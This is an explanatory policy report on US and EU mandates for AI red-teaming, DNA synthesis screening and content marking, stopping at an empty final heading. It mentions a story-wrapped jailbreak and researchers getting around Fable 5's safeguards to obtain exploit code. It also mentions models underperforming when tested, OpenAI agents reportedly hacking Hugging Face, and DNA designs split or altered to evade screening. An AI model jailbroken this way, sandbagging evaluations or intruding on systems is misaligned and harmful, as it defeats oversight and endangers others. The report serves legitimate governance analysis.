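# Government mandates for AI red-teaming, biological synthesis screening and content provenance

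## What the three kinds of mandate require and the terms they use

Governments have asked for three technical safeguards against the misuse of artificial intelligence. In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI model do harm before a company releases it. In synthesis screening, a DNA manufacturer checks the order and the buyer before making the DNA. In content provenance, a mark lets people or software identify where a picture, recording or text came from after it leaves the program that generated it. A safeguard is mandated when a government requires it by statute, regulation, order or condition of funding. A framework that companies join by choice is voluntary, even if a government wrote it.

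The duties fall on different industries. Testing applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which laws usually identify by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Marking applies to the makers of image, sound and text generators and to people who publish the output. Screening applies to DNA suppliers, which may have nothing to do with AI. The argument for a safeguard at this stage is that a dangerous design harms nobody until someone makes it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a newsletter article, calls the suppliers one of the few chokepoints between design and production. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), since revoked, covered all three safeguards in one American document, and several of its definitions remain useful.

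### Testing a model

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI model can do or will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, includes tests run both before and after a model's release.

Red-teaming is evaluation in which the tester acts as an adversary. A shop red-teams its security when it pays someone to try to leave with unpaid goods. Someone testing a chatbot might hide a forbidden request inside a bedtime story to see whether the model answers.

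The term has become looser in American usage. The 2023 order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", most often with adversarial methods. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, keeps that core wording. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that the order's definition goes beyond security and does not strictly require an attack. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) reported that people use the word for any programme that lets users try prompts and see what goes wrong. If a law adopts the loose definition and adds nothing, a company can meet a red-teaming duty with a fairly undemanding exercise.

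Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already had. A leaking tap will do as an illustration. Suppose 40 out of 100 people can fix one with the help of a search engine, and 60 out of another 100 can fix it when they also have a chatbot. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, would divide the second result by the first and report an uplift ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the chatbot added nothing. If nobody in the search-engine group succeeds and somebody in the chatbot group does, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a warning that the system has given people an ability they lacked. (The ratio needs the raw numbers beside it: going from 1 success in 1,000 to 2 doubles performance just as going from 40 in 100 to 80 does.)

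Red-teaming alone cannot supply this figure. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that most exercises stop once the model has produced harmful text, so nobody learns whether a person could act on it or could have found the same thing with a web search. They propose an experiment with at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI system. The AI-alone condition shows whether the human contributed anything or merely passed on the machine's answer. Because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, they substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. It is hard to determine how well success at the substitute predicts success at the real task.

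### Checking an order for DNA

Synthesis screening means checking an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before making or shipping it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, industry executive Jason Gammack describes how a supplier compares the order with sequences from pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

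A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA that triggers closer screening of an order, though it does not by itself mean the order will be refused. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes the term in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* as stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. "Linked to" leaves it unclear which sequences count. A list organised by species will flag harmless genes from a dangerous virus, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that the American framework of 2024 let suppliers exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk. Such a list can also miss a sequence with a harmful function if it comes from an unlisted organism. EBRC (2025), an American engineering-biology consortium, therefore urged the US government to define the term by the hazard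 of the sequence and move beyond lists of regulated organisms.

Some laboratories make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesizer instead of ordering it from a supplier. Screening orders placed with suppliers does not cover this DNA, so a rule that covers it has to apply to the synthesizer or its sale.

### Marking content

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. Several methods can convey it, and they fail in different ways.

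A watermark is a signal that software can detect, embedded in the content itself so that it travels with the content. The White House order described AI watermarks as information "typically difficult to remove", which is better read as a design goal than as a finding.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file with a cryptographic signature, which lets software detect whether someone has altered the record. Anyone can still remove the record from the file. The main standard for such records is C2PA.

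A visible label is a notice people can see or hear, like the word "advertisement" at the top of a magazine page. People don't need software to detect it, but it works only while it stays on the content and people notice it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* assigns marking and labelling to different parties. Companies that provide generators add machine-readable marks. Those who use the generators to publish, whom EU law calls deployers, label deepfakes and some texts about matters of public interest, and the code supplies an optional EU icon for these labels. The code treats satire and other artistic work separately.

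### The legal forms a requirement can take

A government can attach the same technical demand to quite different legal machinery.

The simplest form of mandate is a statute with fines, such as the EU's AI Act, which binds the companies within its scope whether or not they have dealings with the government. American legislators have also proposed a statute for DNA, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require screening from every supplier that sells to US customers, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour.

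A condition of research funding applies only to those who take the money. According to NTI's summary of the White House policy of 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those who violate the policy can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The duty falls on buyers, but it affects suppliers because they can lose customers. Privately funded laboratories can still buy from any supplier. A later administration can also revise such a policy without asking Congress.

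A duty to report requires a company to give the government information. The 2023 order imposed this duty on developers of AI models whose training runs exceeded 10^26 operations. They had to submit their red-team test results and a description of their safety measures, but the order set no standard that the results had to meet. Defense One (2023) quoted the AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus, who wanted something closer to drug approval, as complaining that companies "only have to share results of internal testing", however bad the risks.

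Under a procurement rule, the government buys only from firms that meet its terms. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends using federal purchasing to support DNA screening. Hopkins also argues that American conditions for market access could spread the practice abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The strength of a procurement rule depends on the government's share of the market, which is very small for some products.

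The last kind is a voluntary code, such as the EU's code on AI-generated content, that helps companies prove they comply with a binding law. The AI Act's duties to mark and label content apply whether or not a company signs the code. But the European Commission offers signatories a simpler way to show that they comply, and intends enforcement to focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways.

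Codes of that sort are easy to confuse with plain guidance, which has no binding law behind it. The United States has had both guidance and funding conditions for DNA screening, sometimes in documents that look alike. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from the preparedness office of the US health department, describes guidance recommending checks on sequences and customers. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes requirements "as a condition of receiving" federal research money. A laboratory could ignore the recommendation without penalty, but ignoring the framework put its grants at risk.

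### Four questions to ask of any mandate

Because the labels mislead so easily, it helps to put the same questions to every case:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must they do?
3. Who verifies it?
4. What follows a breach?

Under a hypothetical law passed by a parliament, every company that sells voice-cloning software to the public must watermark each recording the software produces. An accredited laboratory must test the watermark once a year. If a company fails, the regulator may fine it up to 2% of its annual sales.

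The rule applies only to sellers, so it does not cover a hobbyist who gives a cloning program away or a person who posts a fake recording of a politician. Sellers must add a watermark, but the rule does not specify whether it has to survive a phone call or conversion to a smaller file, so a fragile one would comply. An outside laboratory verifies compliance, but the reliability of that check depends on who picks and pays the laboratory, and on what happens when the company changes its software a week after the test. A company that breaks the rule is fined, but the regulator cannot take its product off the market, so a company with large sales could decide that paying the fine is cheaper than fixing the problem.

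If companies certify their own compliance instead, the duty and the fine stay the same on paper, but the regulator will learn of a breach only if a journalist, a competitor or a victim finds it.

### When a method is mature enough to mandate

A legislature can answer all four questions clearly and still demand something nobody knows how to do reliably. Defense One reported that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, raised this objection to the 2023 order almost immediately, saying that some of the order's fixes, including standards for red-teaming, did not yet exist and would be difficult to create. A method is ready for a mandate when it has a measurable standard, known error rates, a test others can repeat, and some resistance to people trying to defeat it.

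A measurable standard lets two inspectors reach the same verdict on the same product. The EU code calls for marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible", but an inspector needs a number or a procedure for each of these qualities. DNA screening software is closer to having a measurable standard. According to EBRC, NIST has a test data set for it, with definitions of "pass" and "fail" that industry generally supports. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets an industry-wide target that by 2030, 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-teaming. The target does not specify how many dangerous sequences any one supplier may miss.

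Error rates come in pairs, misses and false alarms, and a clean test result means little without them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company laboratory, works out how little. Suppose a regulator wants to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 from a better one that does so half as often. A tester tries 520 prompts and sees no harm. The worse model would produce that clean sheet about 59% of the time and the better model about 77% of the time. Dividing one by the other gives the weight of the evidence:

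(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. Someone who started with a 50% chance that the model was the worse one should still put the chance at about 44%. The same test is far more useful for more common harms. If it has to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from a rate of 1 in 200, the ratio falls to about 0.07, and the chance drops from 50% to about 7%.

The number of prompts needed rises in proportion to the harm's rarity. On Kaur's figures, 100,000 clean results would not halve the odds if the harm rate were below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has established whether serious help with weapons is that rare. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are close to independent trials.

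A skilled attack can provide more evidence of a model's safety than a long list of prompts if it succeeds more often against unsafe models than safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, when an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt yields as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. If the attack breaks 90% of both, a failed attempt yields no evidence. Reports tend to feature the attackers' success rate, but a regulator cannot determine from a high rate alone how much evidence a failed attack provides.

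Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many red-team campaigns cannot be repeated because they are run in private and end in a short summary with too little detail. Companies also choose different tasks and scoring rules, so their results cannot be compared. A shared public test solves part of this problem but creates another, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls data contamination. When benchmark questions end up in the training data, scores go up even though the model may be no better.

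When people deliberately try to evade a safeguard, the relevant error rate is the one that remains after a capable person has spent time looking for a way through. An average over ordinary orders or prompts is the wrong figure because people adapt to safeguards. Gammack warns that AI could redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the database, or split a design into parts that look harmless when a supplier reviews them separately. Kaur notes that models can also perform below their ability when they detect a test. ChinaTalk points out that a screening system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap.

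Legislators can act before all of these conditions are met, because a weaker legal form can suit an immature method. The White House order directed NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, the order required developers to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other dangers. This allowed the government to collect results before anyone had agreed on what counted as passing.

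## Executive Order 14110: three mandates in one American order, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only where a statute lets the president do so. For model testing, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. For DNA screening, he relied on the government's control over its research grants. The provisions on synthetic content mostly assigned work to agencies and did not require companies to mark such content.

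### Reports on training and red-teaming

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The White House defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

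A company can't apply that definition with much confidence before it has trained the model. The order therefore used computing power as the trigger until Commerce set technical conditions of its own:

- more than 10^26 operations to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations, if the training data were mainly biological sequences;
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

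A cluster that just met the reporting threshold would need about 11.6 days at its theoretical maximum speed to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would need about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. At full speed, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

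Besides their red-team results and safety measures, developers had to report their training plans, how they secured the training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the weights were protected. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and capacity, whether or not they trained models on it. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose.

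The order set no pass mark for red-team tests. If a developer's red team found that a new model gave a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, section 4.2 required the developer to report the result to the Commerce Department and describe what it had done in response, but did not prohibit it from releasing the model.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The order based this requirement on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

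### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce agency that surveys defence suppliers, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The Defense Production Act bars publication of such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. Outsiders therefore could not judge how thorough the answers were.

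In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent system. Under the draft, which appears in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), reporting would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company emails the bureau if it has carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or plans to do either within six months.
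2. The bureau sends questions about training, security, model weights and red-team results. The company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row, after which it can stop.

The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including companies' foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. But the bureau estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and put the total burden for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models, and the bureau acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

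The draft raised the order's networking speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre. It counted one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations, which prevented developers from halving a model's reported total by counting the pair as one. It also left models trained mainly on biological sequences to a separate survey. The order had set its lowest threshold for those models, but the quarterly system would have covered them only if they also crossed the general threshold.

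If a company failed to notify the bureau, the government could have compelled it to produce the information, and the company might have faced criminal prosecution, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). There was no penalty for a bad red-team result.

The larger weakness was verification, because the bureau would have depended on what companies chose to test and how they described it. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, asked for broader quarterly reports that would represent red-team results more faithfully. It also proposed a confidential channel through which employees could contact the government, and a registry of large collections of chips. The employee channel would have improved verification, since staff are often the only people outside management who know which tests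 a company ran and which it left out.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, a little over three months before the change of administration. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes the rule as proposed but not final, based on a copy from that November. Commerce did not finalise it before Biden left office.

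### The missing standard for red-teaming

The order was meant to give red-team reports a common method. NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developers, who were then to report results "based on" them. The Department of Energy had the same period to plan its own tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.

NIST published several documents in response. The one closest to the reporting duty was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the AI Safety Institute, then a new body inside NIST. It recommends that developers anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure that risk, and decide before release how much risk they will accept. The first draft came out in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, days before the revocation. Following either draft was voluntary, and neither set a score a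 model had to reach.

This left the order relying mainly on its stopgap, which required developers to report whatever tests they had already run. A company that had tested little could comply with a short report.

### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct industry in support of the national defence, and critics thought it a strange basis for AI oversight. At a House hearing in March 2024, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, the technology-policy analyst Neil Chilson argued that the president lacked the authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies. In his view, the order would use a law meant for production to let the government surveil a whole industry for unrelated risks. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should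 Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* called this use of the Act an overreach and recommended that Congress reconsider the law.

The defence starts with the text of the Act, which lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as may be needed to enforce or administer it. The Act also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Congress has widened the purposes for which a president can use these powers. In written testimony to a House committee, Nicastro (2024) listed a broader definition of national defence among the changes made over the years, and the definition now includes homeland security.

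The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that because makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI models, the government needs to know which companies can build the most powerful ones, whether those models behave reliably, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. The bureau said the government also needs to know what the models could do in hostile hands, so that it can decide whether to invest in countermeasures. In the bureau's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the official in charge described the rule as part of the bureau's long history of surveying defence industries.

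This argument is strong for clusters, training plans and the security of model weights, which are facts about industrial capacity like those in other defence surveys. It is weaker for a red-team result on biological weapons, because the bureau also had to argue that the result matters to defence production since the government may have to pay for protection against what the model can do. Chilson's objection is strongest here. Still, the homeland-security wording helps the government, and asking for a test result is much less intrusive than banning a product. The question was still unsettled when the order was revoked.

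According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, Biden used Title VII of the Act, which covers information-gathering, and not Title I, which lets the government compel companies to put its needs first. That difference became important later. Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the AI company Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use or lose its government contract. Defense officials also warned that they might invoke the Act. Lawfare thought they probably meant Title I, which it called an enormous escalation. Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but it did little to show that such a different demand would be lawful.

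### DNA screening through research grants

Section 4.4(b) used federal research funding to require DNA synthesis screening indirectly. It gave the White House science office, OSTP, 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" DNA suppliers to screen orders. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to make buying from suppliers that followed the framework a condition of funding. Suppliers could decline to follow the framework, so the binding requirement applied to researchers with federal grants.

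This was still a big change. Screening had been voluntary for American suppliers until then, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The health department had recommended it in 2010 and updated its advice in 2023, and most commercial suppliers had promised, through an industry consortium, to screen. CSET expected the grant condition to cover most biological research, but concluded that Congress would have to require screening for everyone if the main worry is a lone attacker without federal money.

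The order required fairly little proof that suppliers followed the framework. A funding agency could accept a supplier's own statement that it did. NIST was to work with industry on technical specifications and on ways to check compliance. Within 180 days of the framework, the Department of Homeland Security was to develop a method for stress-testing suppliers' screening systems, and then report the results each year to senior White House officials. The stress tests were the most promising part, because they could have revealed a supplier that claimed to screen but missed dangerous orders. But the order set no penalty for failing a test and didn't require the government to tell the supplier's customers.

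OSTP issued the framework in 2024. CSET had already asked whether it would cover benchtop synthesizers, a question the order left open.

### Reports about synthetic content

Section 4.5 was the weakest of the three by some distance. It set out a sequence of paperwork:

1. Within 240 days, Commerce reports on existing ways to authenticate content, label it, detect synthetic material, and stop generators from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.
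2. Within 180 days of that report, Commerce writes guidance on the available tools.
3. Within 180 days of the guidance, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish.

The final step concerned the government's own output. It might eventually have let citizens check that a video really came from a federal agency, but section 4.5 did not require a company whose software produced fake videos of the agency's director to mark them. The order asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to "consider" changes but didn't require it to make any. Such changes could in time have affected companies that sell to the government.

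NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), numbered AI 100-4, came out of this process. It surveys the technical options, including watermarks, signed metadata and detection software, and discusses how to test them. It is a useful reference but is not binding. The methods were uneven, so a survey was a sensible first step, but it did not increase the amount of marked content available to the public.

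The timetable was slow. If each agency had used all the time it was allowed, OMB's instructions would have been due in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

### What the revocation ended

Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on his first day back in office, cancelling many of his predecessor's actions. A later order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), put the number at 78 orders and memoranda.

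The president no longer required developers to report on training and red-teaming. The order behind the proposed reporting rule was gone, and because the rule had never taken effect, Commerce had no regulation to repeal. Agencies were no longer instructed to tie grants to screening, run stress tests or label government content.

Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the documents agencies had already issued, including the 2024 screening framework. NIST's publications had always been voluntary, so anyone could go on using them. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. According to AILA (2025), the American association of immigration lawyers, it required agency heads to identify anything done under Biden's order that might conflict with the new goal of American dominance in AI, and then suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. AILA could not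 tell at the time whether visa policies that resulted from Biden's order would survive. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, adds that OMB had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

The reporting duty began quickly under Biden and ended quickly under Trump because neither president needed a vote in Congress. The bureau's survey went out 88 days after Biden signed the order, and few legislatures could have passed a law on frontier models in that time. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before it repeals one. Commerce was still several months from finishing one, or perhaps longer, given how contested the legal basis was.

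The underlying power remained in the Defense Production Act. A later president could send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, which it has done many times.

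## Voluntary federal testing in the United States since 2025

After Trump revoked Biden's order, some AI developers still agreed to let federal testers examine their models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump formalized this practice in Executive Order 14409, asking developers for early access but not requiring it. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic then shut both off worldwide.

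### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the industry. The main ones were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The process has four steps:

1. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
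2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30-day period comes before the first release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use the model. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer two days of access and still satisfy the order's wording. The order sets no consequence for a bad test result.

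It is also narrower than Biden's order, because the benchmark measures only hacking, not biological dangers. A developer can no longer tell from its own computing records whether a model is covered, and has to ask the government.

Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Next Web reported that companies can decline to take part without penalty. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Trump had reportedly heard from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

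Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that a White House official said the agencies had met their 1 August deadline. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to qualify or how reliable the tests are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also points out that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is valuable. It recommends that federally funded research centres assess the models and that NIST publish the criteria.

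### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

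The government therefore used a legal power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, although the worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's way of complying. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

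Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government sent the letter after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

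This account comes from a company defending its product, and Commerce has offered much less detail. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position. The administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military use makes it harder to treat the directive as a purely technical judgment.

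All of this happened even though the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and private testers had helped red-team Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

Commerce eased the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He mentioned in his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raised more false alarms on ordinary coding work. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls, 18 days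 after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable the next day.

The letter's legal basis is doubtful. American export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, which usually means handing over something like source code. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that existing rules give little support for calling this exchange a release. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

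Commerce's best reply is that access to a model starts to resemble handing over the technology if a foreign laboratory can use it to copy the model's abilities. The laboratory could do this through distillation, sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the export rules don't treat showing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can recover much of the source code from it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

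Section 3(c) of Trump's order only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the order did not bar the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

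By the end of June, Anthropic had voluntarily promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for their research. These promises built on nearly two years of cooperation, but they came after Commerce had shown that it could disrupt a product overnight. Mayer Brown describes another developer that limited a new release to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. No published rule required the company to agree, but the Fable letter had given it good reason to comply.

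### The White House Accord

In July, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. By mid-September the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development. Trump dismissed those calls, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), Trump called the agreement morally binding, and the companies promised to set up teams to run internal controls that monitor their models' abilities, have an independent board committee oversee those teams, and work with outside auditors.

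Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Super Intelligence Accord is not legally binding. No statute backs it, so no agency can fine a company for breaking it. If a signatory dismisses its auditor, Trump can criticise the company or look for some other power to use against it, but the Accord gives him no penalty to impose.

The Accord gained some dates on 3 December, when members of the White House's AI task force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable:

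- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The auditor could therefore arrive a month before the company has settled the standards for the audit. An honest company could still learn a lot from it, but because the company will choose the auditor and write the standards, there is a risk that a careless one will write standards it already meets. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported at the time of the signing that the White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation.

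### Rules for agencies that use AI

The White House requires more of federal agencies than of AI developers. OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024 under Biden's order, covered agencies' use of AI that could affect people's safety or rights, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to assess each such system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. An agency that missed the deadline without an extension or waiver had to stop using the system.

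OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025, after Trump told it to revise Biden's policy. The new version combined the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year to adopt the minimum practices. Agencies must still test systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment, and stop using a system that does not comply.

Both memoranda let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The waiver is the weakest part of the scheme because that officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. The rules exclude national security systems. They affect developers only indirectly, because an agency may need a supplier's help to test what it has bought.

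### The American AI Security Act

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make review compulsory for developers. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations with the NSA and the Defense Department. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

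The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The deadline would prevent officials from blocking a model by never finishing the review. But an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline, which is most likely when several companies submit models at once.

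The bill went to two House committees late in a Congress that ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what form their AI legislation would take.

### Whether review should be compulsory

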